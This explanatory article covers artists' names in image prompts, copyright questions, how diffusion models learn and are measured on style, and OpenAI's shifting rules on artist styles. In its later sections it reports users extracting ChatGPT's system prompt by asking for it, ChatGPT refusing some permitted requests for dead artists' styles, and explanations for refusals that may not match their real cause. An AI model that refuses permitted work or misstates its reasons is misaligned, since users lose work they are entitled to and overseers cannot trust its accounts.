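# Living artists, style imitation and the copyright pressures behind image model rules

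## The dispute over artists' names in image prompts

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a new picture from a written request. The public has had easy access to such programs since 2022, and users soon noticed that adding an artist's name to a request changes the look of the result. Illustrators whose names were used this way objected, and some sued. Several companies that run image models now refuse certain names. Copyright is central to the dispute, but much of the dispute is about other issues.

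Style imitation means making a new picture that looks like an artist's work without copying any particular picture. Suppose a user types "a harbour at dawn in the style of" followed by the name of a living illustrator. Within seconds, the model produces a harbour the illustrator never painted. The boats, quay and layout are new, but the palette, the brushwork and the way light falls on the water look like the illustrator's.

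A user who names an illustrator in a prompt for a picture of a harbour may only want a birthday card. The illustrator may still object, for largely unrelated reasons. The company that built the model may have copied the illustrator's pictures without asking. The generated picture may take the place of a commission. And if the user posts it online with the prompt attached, people who search for the illustrator's name will find harbours that the illustrator did not make.

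### What the user types and what the model does with it

Some prompts, the written requests users give an image model, are plain sentences, but many are strings of keywords that users have picked up from one another. One prompt in a collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, describes a crowd listening to its new king and ends with "highly detailed, Artstation, painting by greg rutkowski". Users add the name of ArtStation, a website where artists post their portfolios, hoping for a more polished picture.

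Developers train an image model on a very large collection of captioned pictures, called the training data. The model is a large set of numbers, which training gradually adjusts until the pictures it produces fit the words it is given. If enough captions contain an artist's name, using that name in a prompt influences the output. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, drew its training data from LAION-5B, a data set compiled from the web by the German nonprofit LAION. According to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022), the technologist Andy Baio looked at 12 million of the 600 million images in Stable Diffusion's training data, and a large share of them came from third-party sites such as Pinterest and the art shop Fine Art America. An artist's pictures could therefore end up in the training data through pages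 that the artist did not run.

Anyone with a copy of a trained model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on only one artist's pictures produces a model that specialises in that artist, and its output is style mimicry in the narrow sense. Stability AI made this possible for everyone by releasing Stable Diffusion for free download. The model's licence forbids unlawful uses, which leaves the responsibility with users.

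A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more control. Many people reach an image model through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which receives the operator's written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's request. The operator can include a rule in those instructions to keep certain artists' names out of image prompts.

### The law in brief

Copyright gives the maker of an original picture the exclusive right, for a limited term, to copy it, adapt it and sell the copies. It protects a particular expression but not the idea, method or style behind it, a principle known as the idea–expression distinction. A painter who shows a dragon over a burning castle can stop other people from reproducing that painting, but not from painting their own dragons over castles in the same thick amber light.

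Fair use is a defence in US law that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Other countries have their own exceptions, some narrower. In 2022 Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told MIT Technology Review that the British exception for training AI covered only noncommercial purposes.

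Vincent van Gogh died in 1890, and his paintings are in the public domain, which consists of the works that copyright does not protect in a given country. In *Unpacking the US Copyright Office’s Third Report on Generative AI*, Groothaert asked OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 for a view of the sea in Van Gogh's style. The result had the swirling sky and bold brushstrokes of *The Starry Night*. Groothaert needed no permission to generate this image, and would have needed none to print *The Starry Night* itself.

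### Three questions that people run together

Copyright regulates copying, and training a model on an artist's pictures involves downloading and storing copies. The question of whether this is lawful without a licence concerns the developer's conduct, and it arises even if no user ever types the artist's name. US courts have been slow to answer it for image models. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the photo agency Getty Images to pursue most of a suit accusing Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs for training, as Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported. The ruling decided only that Getty had alleged enough to continue. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) expected motions later in the year that could decide the artists' own case against Stability AI.

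Whether a particular output copies a particular picture is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing the two. The US test is whether they are substantially similar, meaning that the new picture takes enough protected expression from the old one to infringe. When Getty sued in Britain, it made separate claims about training and about its content reappearing in the model's output, according to the law firm Milbank.

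People also disagree about whether imitating a style is wrong, whatever the law permits. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, quoted in Kapwing's *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images*, has argued that the history of art is a history of borrowing and adapting earlier techniques. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney academics whom Kapwing also quotes, reply that a general style differs from one so distinctive that it is almost part of somebody's identity. They think a machine that supplies the second kind on request may threaten both the artist's living and the artist's legacy. One can accept Appiah's point that artists may borrow and still worry about strangers borrowing from one working painter, by name, tens of thousands of times.

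Whether a model was trained lawfully, whether its output infringes copyright and whether imitating a style is ethical are separate questions. A developer might train a model unlawfully, and a user might then get a picture that resembles nobody's work. A human painter who imitates a rival's style by hand, without copying any one canvas, raises only the ethical question. The two legal questions may still be connected. In a report on AI training, the US Copyright Office suggested that imitating a style can harm a creator's market even when the output is not substantially similar to any one work. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that this idea is not in the Copyright Act or controlling case law. If judges accept it, a developer's fair use defence for training will depend partly on what users later do with artists' names.

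### Greg Rutkowski in 2022

Greg Rutkowski's case made the dispute public. He is a Polish digital artist who paints dragons, wizards and misty landscapes in a style heavily influenced by classical painting, and he has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons, Magic: The Gathering and the video game Horizon Forbidden West. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and within a month his name was among the terms people most often typed into it.

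MIT Technology Review took its figures from Lexica, a website that indexed more than 10 million images and prompts from Stable Diffusion. Rutkowski's name had been used as a prompt about 93,000 times, compared with about 2,000 times or fewer each for Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci. The magazine also tested a prompt for a wizard fighting a dragon, with Rutkowski's name at the end. The results were recognisably in his style but too flawed for an art director to accept, with one wizard lacking a head and having spikes in place of arms.

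The magazine gives mostly mundane reasons why prompts named Rutkowski rather than another fantasy painter. He was prolific, and many of his pictures were online at good quality. He had also written English descriptions for them, which help people who use screen readers and also make good training captions. His name had been an example prompt in Disco Diffusion, an earlier image generator. In *It's terrifying*, a 2023 Creative Bloq interview, Rutkowski said that he had become "like a meme" and that some generators had made his name a "default prompt". Some of those 93,000 prompts, then, probably came from people who had copied wording that worked and had no particular interest in Rutkowski.

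Published counts of how often prompts name Rutkowski vary widely, and the largest need care. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) found his name, including slight misspellings, in 41.06% of 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts. That share cannot be typical of all users. Lexica's count of 93,000 is less than 1% of its index, and *Civiverse* (2024), a study of prompts for open-source models between September 2023 and April 2024, put his monthly share at roughly 0.5% to 1.1%, generally the highest of any artist. The 72,980 prompts may have come from a community whose users were sharing the same keywords. PC Gamer reported Rutkowski's own claim that his name had been used more than 400,000 times since September 2022.

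Most prompts name no artist. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from Midjourney, a rival image service, *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found no artist's name in 74.5%, one name in 14.7% and several names in the rest. Rutkowski's name appeared far more often than those of the old masters, but still in only a small share of prompts. For the artist, the absolute number matters more than the share. Even 93,000 prompts in about a month is far more than the number of pictures a painter could finish in a lifetime at 20 to 40 hours each, the time Rutkowski says a game illustration takes him.

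He was surprised at first and thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name, to see whether a client had published a piece he had worked on, and found pictures credited to him that he had not made. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he told MIT Technology Review. He feared that people would no longer be able to find his real work. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* also described falsely credited pictures drowning out the originals in searches. According to Creative Bloq, some users even signed the pictures with his name, which confused fans and people in the industry.

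He also feared for his trade. He told Creative Bloq that someone could make a picture in five seconds using his name to guide the style, and that he saw this as a danger to many other artists too. He did not blame the people who typed his name, for whom it was "a cool experiment". He wanted regulation, and wanted companies to rebuild their commercial data sets without artists' work.

These complaints fit the three questions unevenly. The demand about data sets concerns training, while nearly all the others concern his name and his livelihood. In these interviews he does not accuse anyone of reproducing a particular painting, which is the accusation that copyright law supports most strongly.

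### What has happened since

In the autumn of 2022, Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to take their work out of its models. The company later changed Stable Diffusion so that artists' names had less effect, but Creative Bloq judged in 2023 that the change was making little difference. One reason, Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, was that a user had built a generator devoted to Rutkowski's style. A company cannot stop people from doing this once it has released a model for download.

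Rutkowski joined *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a proposed class action by artists against several image companies, on 29 November 2023, according to the Center for Art Law. He was still a plaintiff in January 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). In it, the artists list copying for training and the imitation of their "distinctive artistic styles" as separate issues. They also list whether Midjourney misled the public into thinking that they endorsed its product.

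People have continued to use Rutkowski's name in prompts. Kapwing, a video-editing company, searched Midjourney's public chat server for 897 keywords and by August 2025 had found 134,695 prompts that named him. That placed him second among illustrators, behind the Chinese digital artist WLOP with 166,415. As Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney* noted, Kapwing could count only the names on its list. Other artists may therefore rank higher. Leonardo had 61,259 prompts in the same count, so Rutkowski led him by about two to one, compared with more than forty to one in Lexica's figures. The services and periods differ, but the extreme gap of 2022 appears to have been specific to that time.

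*Stylebreeder* (2024) found a similar mixture of living and dead artists on another platform, Artbreeder. Rutkowski came third with 521,464 mentions, behind the illustrators Tom Bagshaw and Stanley "Artgerm" Lau. Alphonse Mucha, the Czech poster designer who died in 1939, came eleventh. Kapwing counted 230,794 Midjourney prompts naming Mucha, more than for any other artist.

The public evidence about Rutkowski's career is thin and mostly his own testimony. In 2023 he said he felt lucky to work for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic, where art directors "appreciate a human hand". In June 2026 he was still painting fantasy scenes in traditional media on large canvases, according to Creative Bloq's *While AI rips of this artist's work, he still uses traditional media* (2026). His continued work doesn't show what commissions he has lost, or what has happened to illustrators with fewer loyal clients.

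### A restriction that copyright does not seem to require

Style alone has no independent copyright protection in the United States, as Lowenstein Sandler notes in a commentary on the Copyright Office's report. The Office had asked the public in 2023 whether there should be protection against AI imitation of artistic style, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. Some companies restrict style imitation even without such protection. OpenAI announced in 2023 that DALL-E 3 would decline requests for the style of a living artist, PC Gamer reported in *OpenAI's new DALL-E 3 AI image generator isn't allowed to copy*. At one point, OpenAI's system prompt for ChatGPT instead ruled out the styles of artists whose latest work came after 1912.

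The living-artist rule and the date rule both block requests for Rutkowski's style and allow requests for Van Gogh's. They differ on artists like Mucha, who is long dead but kept painting well after 1912. Only the living-artist rule allows requests for his style. His work is in the public domain in much of the world, so a user there could lawfully print and sell one of his posters, but under the date rule could not ask ChatGPT for a new picture that looked like one.

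## How an image model learns and reproduces an artist's style

Stable Diffusion learned to imitate Alphonse Mucha's style from captioned pictures, without instructions from anyone at Stability AI. Captions containing "Mucha" tended to accompany pictures of women framed by curling hair and flowers, so the model linked his name to that look during training. Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from Stable Diffusion, because both the model and its captioned training pictures are open to researchers.

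### From captions to a style

An image model works with numbers, so a text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called vectors. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a system made by OpenAI. Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* that CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Training adjusts both until a picture's vector is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of unrelated captions. If "Mucha" often appears in captions for the same sort of poster, the name's vector ends up close to the vectors of such posters.

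A diffusion model makes the picture. During training, software adds random speckle, called noise, to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and the caption's vectors. When the caption names Mucha, the model's errors are smaller if its predictions fit a picture with flowing outlines and muted colours, so training gradually strengthens the link between his name and those features. The finished model uses the same numbers to produce his outlines as it does for every other artist and subject, and it holds no separate collection of his posters.

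To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, over 50 steps in the default settings of Stable Diffusion 1.5. At every step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + 7.5 × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The multiplier, 7.5 by default, helps explain why two words at the end of a prompt can change a whole picture. The model can also combine an artist's name with a subject the artist never painted, such as a harbour, because it learned what harbours look like from other people's pictures.

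### Fine-tuning without a name

Fine-tuning teaches a model an artist's style without relying on the original captions. A user collects some of the artist's pictures, captions them with any word, even an invented one, and continues training the model on them. Using that word in a prompt then produces the style, whether or not the artist's name had any effect before.

A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduces the computation needed to fine-tune an image model. It leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, LoRA might train two thin blocks, one of 1,000 by 4 and one of 4 by 1,000, and add their product to the original. That means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million, and the result is a small file that users can share.

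An image model may need very few pictures to learn an artist's style. *Learning from Small Data* (2026), a conference talk, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 99 fragments of four surviving works by Almenak, a 17th-century painter active in Carniola, in what is now Slovenia. Even a model originally trained only on photographs can pick up a painter's style from a small sample.

### Putting a number on resemblance

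Whether the result looks like the artist's work is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers try to measure it. They run both pictures through an encoder and compare the two vectors, called embeddings. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

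Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, roughly for loose brushwork and warm colour. A painting gets (3, 4) and an imitation gets (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A third picture at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 against the painting. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few of them correspond to a single recognisable trait such as brushwork.

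The choice of encoder strongly affects how similar two styles appear to be. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which mostly describe subjects, so it may score two harbour paintings as similar even when their styles clearly differ. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced an encoder meant for style, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), trained on about 500,000 pictures by artists. The paper also tested how well humans match styles, using 30 people new to the task.

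Someone still has to set the threshold for similarity. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts AI pictures as having a style of their own only if their embeddings lie at least 0.25 from those of human artists' works. The researchers chose that figure, and courts don't have to use it.

### An early test on living artists

Casper and colleagues used CLIP to classify Stable Diffusion's imitations of artists. They picked 70 living artists who published or sold work online and had more than 100 pictures in the model's training data. They prompted version 1.5 with "Artwork from" and each artist's name, then used CLIP to match the images to 73 labels: the 70 names and three generic ones, such as "Digital Artwork". Over ten rounds, CLIP matched images to the right artist 81.0% of the time. With 70 randomly generated names in place of the artists, the rate was 8.6%,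 and random guessing would give 1.4%. For the 250 artists with the most training pictures, the rate was 81.2%.

This is good evidence that the names affected the images, but weaker evidence that a person would recognise the artist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so it shares associations with CLIP, which was also used to assess the images. If CLIP associates a name with purple skies, the model may produce purple skies and CLIP may then match the image to the artist, regardless of the brushwork.

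A second test compared one real picture by each artist with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists (90%), the real picture was significantly closer to the imitations of that artist. But when the researchers assigned the real pictures to artists at random, about 16 of the 70 artists also had a significant match, which is a lot for a test meant to make false matches rare. The ten imitations of an artist resemble one another, so they probably shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

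### How many pictures a name needs

Neither test measures how much of an artist's work a model must be trained on before it can imitate the artist's style. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) call this number the imitation threshold in *How Many Images Does It Take?*. Measuring it directly would mean training many models, each on a different number of pictures by the same artist. They estimated that even an economical version of this experiment would cost about $10 million, so they compared different artists within existing models.

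"How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?" covers 400 classical and 400 modern artists, ranging from some with no pictures in the training data to Van Gogh, with about 213,000. It counts an artist's pictures by searching the captions for the name, then using a classifier to discard pictures that are not the artist's. The classifier was necessary because, across the paper's experiments with art and faces, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a name contained that artist's work or that person's face.

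The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures per artist and used CSD to compare them with the most similar training pictures. Finally, they ordered the artists by their number of training pictures and used an algorithm to find the threshold, the number at which the average similarity score first jumps.

| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | 416 | 412 |
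| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 330 | 292 |

The threshold for art is roughly 200 to 400 pictures. Thresholds for faces went higher, so the study's overall range is 200 to 700. To check their estimates, the researchers trained models on new concepts with varying numbers of pictures, and the resulting thresholds came within 10% of those estimates.

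The figures are less exact than their published margins of error of one to four pictures suggest. Those margins come from repeating the calculation on different samples of artists, and they don't cover changes in the method. An earlier draft, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), put the classical threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 at 112, little more than a third of the final figure. In the draft's small check against human judgment of style, a single art expert rated pictures for 20 styles and agreed with the threshold on 95% of them. The style encoder also could not tell the prints of Kitagawa Utamaro from those of Tsukioka Yoshitoshi, two Japanese artists of different generations.

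A little-known illustrator with 50 captioned pictures in the training data probably has little to fear from people typing their name into an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a service that refuses the name is mostly blocking requests that wouldn't have worked. But the threshold is an average for a whole class of artists, so it can't show whether the model can imitate a particular one. The French painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had only 19 pictures under his full name, far below the threshold, but *How Many Images Does It Take?* found 15,850 for plain "Mossa", and the model imitated him well. Casper's minimum of 100 pictures was also below every threshold in the table, yet CLIP chose the correct artist more often than any other label for 69 of those 70 artists.

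The threshold also applies only to a model's original training. If an illustrator has 50 pictures online, that is more than enough for someone else to try fine-tuning a model on them.

### What changed in Stable Diffusion 2.0

In late 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which replaced CLIP's text encoder with OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart. Users found that artists' names had less effect. The diffusion model receives the prompt only as vectors from the encoder, so a name could lose its effect even if all of the artist's pictures were still in the training data. If the new encoder treats "Greg Rutkowski" much like any unfamiliar name, the model has little basis for associating the name with his paintings of dragons.

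The threshold study gives this some support. Version 2.1, which also uses OpenCLIP, needed about 290 pictures by a modern artist, compared with about 210 for version 1.5. Verma's team suspected that the encoder caused the difference, and in the draft they tested this on politicians' faces. Five releases of the first series, all using CLIP, had nearly the same threshold, between 234 and 252 pictures, while version 2.1 needed 369. But those five releases also shared their training data, and version 2.1 used a larger, multilingual collection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the data.

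It is unclear whether Stability AI meant to weaken the effect of artists' names in version 2.0, so the release should not be treated as a deliberate rule about living artists. The company had a motive, because Rutkowski and others had asked that autumn for their work to be removed. But a new encoder could have had this effect whatever the reason for choosing it, and the measurements can't establish intent.

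*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* reports tests of artists' names in two later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev. The names often changed little or nothing, and most of the results looked like photographs. The paper suggests that filtering of the training data may be responsible. It adds that these models may still produce a style if the user describes it, which a list of blocked names would not catch.

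### Working back from the picture to the name

A platform that wants to police style imitation often has only the finished picture. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names* measured how well software can tell from the picture which artist the prompt named. Its dataset contains 1.95 million generated pictures covering 110 artists, made mostly by putting different names into the same prompts so that a method could not rely on linking an artist to a subject, such as castles. Some prompts were short, such as "A picture of [subject] in the style of [artist]", and others were long prompts taken from real Midjourney users.

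No method exceeded 91% accuracy in any version of the task. On Stable Diffusion XL images, the best classifier picked the right artist out of 100 for 76.4% of those made from short prompts and 40.7% of those made from long ones. On images from PixArt-Σ, which responds less to artists' names, its accuracy was 41.9% and 12.9%. The classifier cannot identify artists outside its list of 100, which is a limitation because users can type any artist's name.

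The researchers also tested how well the methods could sort pictures by whether the artist was in the public domain, which is close to applying a date rule. They set the cut-off at 95 years after death. The best methods were right about 91% of the time on short prompts and 74% on long ones, compared with 55% for always answering "public domain". These results, too, depend on knowing all the possible artists in advance.

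Artists are hardest to identify from a picture when the prompt names several of them. The team made the same picture with no name, then with one, two and three, and used CLIP to measure how much each added name changed it. With short prompts, the similarity was 0.571 between the pictures with no name and one name, 0.711 between one and two, and 0.782 between two and three. Each new name changes the picture less, and the result is a blend that may look like none of the artists' work. Identification methods were scored out of 100 on how near the top they ranked the right names. The best method's score fell from 77.6 with two names to 61.9 with three on short prompts, and from 45.1 to 35.3 on long ones. CSD, which was trained on real art, scored only 25.0 with three names even on short prompts.

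These scores treat the artist named in the prompt as the correct answer, whether or not the picture resembles that artist's work, so they measure something slightly different from imitation. When a classifier misses Rutkowski, it may have failed to recognize his style, or the model may have produced a dragon that looks nothing like his. If a user describes his style without naming him, the prompt contains no name to score the classifier's answer against.

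### When imitation becomes copying

Much higher scores are possible on an easier task. *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks*, by Castro Elvira, Pineda Rugerio and colleagues, reported 99.4% accuracy with a Siamese network, which runs two pictures through the same encoder and compares the results. The team started from 81,444 paintings on the art site WikiArt and used a version of Stable Diffusion XL to rework each one, sometimes changing only the colours and lighting and sometimes moving the subject to another setting. The network was then given an original, its reworked version and a randomly chosen picture from a different class or style. It was correct if it scored the reworked version as more similar to the original than the random picture was.

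Random guessing would get half of these right, and the random picture was usually easy to rule out. The reworked version was also made from the original, so the network may have been recognising the composition rather than the style. The result is useful for tracing a picture to its source, but it is weak evidence of what happens when somebody types an artist's name. The paper also cites Casper's experiment as finding "90% visual similarity", but the 90% was the share of artists who passed a statistical test.

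Even when a user types only an artist's name, the model can sometimes reproduce a particular picture from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. Verma and colleagues treat imitation more broadly, as output in which the artist is recognisable even if no single source picture is. Duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely. If the same poster appears on hundreds of shopping pages, the model trains on it hundreds of times and gets better at predicting that poster in particular.

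In practice, an artist's style can be hard to separate from the content of a particular work. DALL-E 3's seascape in Van Gogh's style borrowed the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*, which is both typical of his brushwork and a feature of one very famous canvas. The threshold study's method assumes that every training picture contributes equally, so 300 copies of one poster would count the same as 300 different posters, even though the model would mostly learn that one poster from the copies. Fine-tuning on a few works carries a similar risk. Dividing Almenak's four paintings into 99 fragments gave the model more examples but no new compositions.

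Style scores can't distinguish imitation from copying, because an exact copy gets a perfect 1. Researchers use other encoders to detect copies, and the artist-name benchmark used one to remove near-duplicates from its reference pictures. A generated image that scores high for style and low for copying is probably an imitation. If it scores high on both, it needs to be compared side by side with the original, which is also the first step in the legal test of substantial similarity.

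## How image services restrict requests for an artist's style

Companies that restrict style imitation mostly act on the words of the request, because it is hard to tell from a finished picture whose style it imitates. OpenAI's system is the easiest to understand, partly because users got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions behind it.

### From the request to the picture

If a ChatGPT user in October 2023 asked for a village in the style of Henri Matisse, who died in 1954, the request went first to GPT-4, the language model behind the chatbot. GPT-4 wrote a longer prompt and sent that to the image model, DALL·E 3. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) describes typing one line about a posh pelican watching the Monaco Grand Prix and getting four pictures, each made from a different prompt. ChatGPT added yachts he had not asked for, and chose to make a photograph, an illustration, a watercolour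 and a vector image.

This arrangement gave OpenAI several places to stop or change a request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a published account of the model's risks and safeguards, lists five:

- The chat model can refuse to write a prompt.
- Classifiers screen the user's messages for violations of OpenAI's policies.
- Blocklists catch particular words and names.
- ChatGPT rewrites the request, for example to take out a public figure's name.
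- Further classifiers check the finished picture and can withhold it.

The card mentions only two measures for artists' styles, a refusal when someone asks for the style of a living artist and a blocklist of living artists' names that OpenAI would update as required. A blocklist is predictable, but it misses artists OpenAI has not added and users who describe a style without naming anyone. OpenAI had met the second problem with gore, when testers typed "red liquid" to get blood. A language model can recognise an artist from a description, but its answers vary from one conversation to the next.

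A check on the finished picture could catch imitations that the text checks miss. In the 2023 card, OpenAI described such checks for sexual images and public figures, but not for styles. Styles would be harder to check, because even the best classifier in the artist-name study was wrong more than half the time on images made from long prompts. A service relying on such a classifier would miss many imitations and block many pictures that don't imitate an artist.

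OpenAI tested the safeguards for public figures with 500 prompts that it expected to produce images of them. The chat model refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and 0.7% produced an image of a public figure. The card has no similar test for living artists, so it doesn't show how often the living-artist rule worked.

Refusals by the chat model also block some permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator released that March, compares the company's safeguards with and without these refusals. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the rules, adding the refusals raised the share of acceptable outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system granted from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to reflect real use, the refusals made almost no difference to either figure. The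 results combine all of OpenAI's image policies, so the living-artist rule alone could have a larger or smaller effect on permitted requests.

### What replaces the artist's name

ChatGPT's system prompt contained a procedure for rewriting requests that named an artist. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, users could get the text by asking for it. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but ChatGPT gave the same wording on different accounts. Willison also extracted it and thought it was genuine, because language models are good at repeating text they have just received.

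The procedure replaced the artist's name with three adjectives for key aspects of the style, a movement or era, and the artist's main medium. For the Matisse village, the adjectives might be "vibrant", "bold" and "simplified". The movement would be Fauvism, a short-lived style of the 1900s known for strong, unnatural colour, and the medium would be oil paint. A short version of the new prompt might read: "An oil painting of a quiet village, vibrant, bold and simplified, in the Fauvist manner." The actual prompt would be longer, since the system prompt specified more than three sentences of concrete description.

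The new prompt keeps Matisse's colours and outlines, and "Fauvism" may add more of his style than the adjectives do. He was the movement's leading painter, so captions containing the word probably often accompanied his pictures in the training data. But the prompt would suit André Derain, another Fauvist, about as well. It leaves out whatever else the model had learned to associate with Matisse's name, such as his patterned rooms or his late paper cut-outs.

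The procedure probably preserves more of an artist's style if the artist helped to define a movement. For Alphonse Mucha, the prompt might be "a flowing, ornamental, muted Art Nouveau poster in colour lithography", which describes much of his best-known work. For Greg Rutkowski, it might be "a dramatic, misty, painterly piece of contemporary digital fantasy art". Hundreds of illustrators fit that description, so the resulting images would copy less of what is distinctive about his work.

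In the system card's passage on artists' styles, OpenAI compared two pictures. One came from the prompt "A Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors", and the other from the same prompt without "Picasso-inspired". The comparison isolates the effect of the name, but OpenAI gave no measure of how close either cat was to Picasso's work. Researchers could run both prompts many times and score the results with a style encoder, although people would still need to judge whether any resemblance left without the name matters. Picasso was an odd example, since he died in 1973 and the rule the passage explains covered only living artists.

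ChatGPT did not always follow the procedure. On 31 October, Craner (2023), whose company runs workshops on AI, asked it for a village in Matisse's style. ChatGPT's reply listed his vibrant colour, bold outlines and simple forms as the features it would use, but both prompts it then wrote still named him. The first contained "in the style of Henri Matisse", and the second asked for an oil painting "inspired by Henri Matisse". Because Matisse is dead, a blocklist of living artists would not have caught either prompt.

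### From 100 years to 1912 to living artists

OpenAI had two different rules in the first week of October 2023. The system card, dated 3 October, covered living artists. The system prompt, which Willison (2023) quoted on 7 October, covered artists "whose last work was created within the last 100 years". The prompt gave Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples of artists to avoid, and Van Gogh and Gustav Klimt as artists ChatGPT could name. The prompt's rule was much broader, because it covered nearly every living artist and several generations of dead ones.

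Under another line in the same system prompt, ChatGPT had to replace the name of any "creative professional or studio" with a description. That line had no cutoff date, so taken literally it applied to Van Gogh, even though the rule on artists expressly allowed his name.

OpenAI later combined the two. Conitzer and Leben recorded the version in use on 15 February 2024, which ruled out the styles of artists, creative professionals or studios whose latest work came after 1912. The replacement procedure stayed the same, but the permitted examples were now Van Gogh and Goya. Klimt no longer qualified because he worked until his death in 1918, which was more than 100 years before the first rule but after 1912.

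The first cut-off advanced one year each year, while the second was fixed. In February 2024 the 100-year rule would have allowed the styles of artists who stopped working before early 1924, so the new wording moved the cut-off back by about 12 years. Neither version includes a reason for its cut-off, and neither cut-off depends on when the artist died, which many countries use to calculate when copyright expires.

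A date rule also requires ChatGPT to identify when an artist made their last work. This is easy for Picasso, but the model may have no reliable date for a minor illustrator, and the system prompt had no instructions for artists whose last work it could not date.

In the March 2025 addendum, OpenAI again mentioned only living artists. It called this "a conservative approach" while it learned how the creative community was using the new generator. The wording is otherwise nearly the same as in 2023, but the system prompt had since been much stricter than the system card, so a generator could behave quite differently under the same wording. The table applies each rule as written to four artists and a studio.

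| Rule | Van Gogh | Klimt | Picasso | Rutkowski | Studio Ghibli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card, October 2023 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Not covered |
| System prompt, October 2023 | Allowed | Allowed | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced |
| System prompt, February 2024 | Allowed | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced |
| Addendum and OpenAI's statement, March 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

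### Matisse one week, Basquiat the next

Users in 2023 and 2024 often found these rules applied inconsistently. On 24 October 2023, ChatGPT refused Craner's request for a portrait in the style of Matisse because Matisse was "a relatively recent artist". It offered to use three adjectives, an art movement and a medium instead. By 31 October, it went ahead with Matisse's style without objecting. ChatGPT at first agreed to imitate Jean-Michel Basquiat, who died in 1988, but an error stopped it from producing the picture. When Craner asked again, it refused "since he was active within the last 100 years".

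The written policy does not explain why ChatGPT treated the two painters differently, because both fell under the 100-year rule but not the living-artist rule. The system prompt contributed to the confusion. It gave ChatGPT a sentence for declining to reference an artist, a procedure for making the picture anyway, and an instruction to "make no mention of this policy", which ChatGPT did not follow in its reply about Basquiat.

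Bleeding Cool's *ChatGPT Won't Copy Artist Styles Including Jim Lee & Frank Frazetta* describes similar tests under the 1912 rule. ChatGPT declined to draw a caped crusader in the style of Jim Lee, a living comics artist, and offered a general comic-book style instead. It did make pictures when asked for the styles of Frank Frazetta and Steve Ditko, who are both dead. It described the Ditko picture as inspired by comic-book art of the early 1960s, which identifies the period but little that is specific to Ditko.

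Those three results are consistent with a system that refuses living artists and uses the replacement procedure for dead ones. But three prompts are very few, and ChatGPT gave the 1912 rule as its reason for refusing Lee. Its explanations are also weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason unrelated to the refusal.

The site then gave the Jim Lee request to Microsoft's Bing, which also used DALL·E 3, and Bing produced the picture. The image model could still imitate Lee, which is better evidence that the refusal came from the software around it in ChatGPT. Another company could offer the same model without that refusal.

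### Studio Ghibli in March 2025

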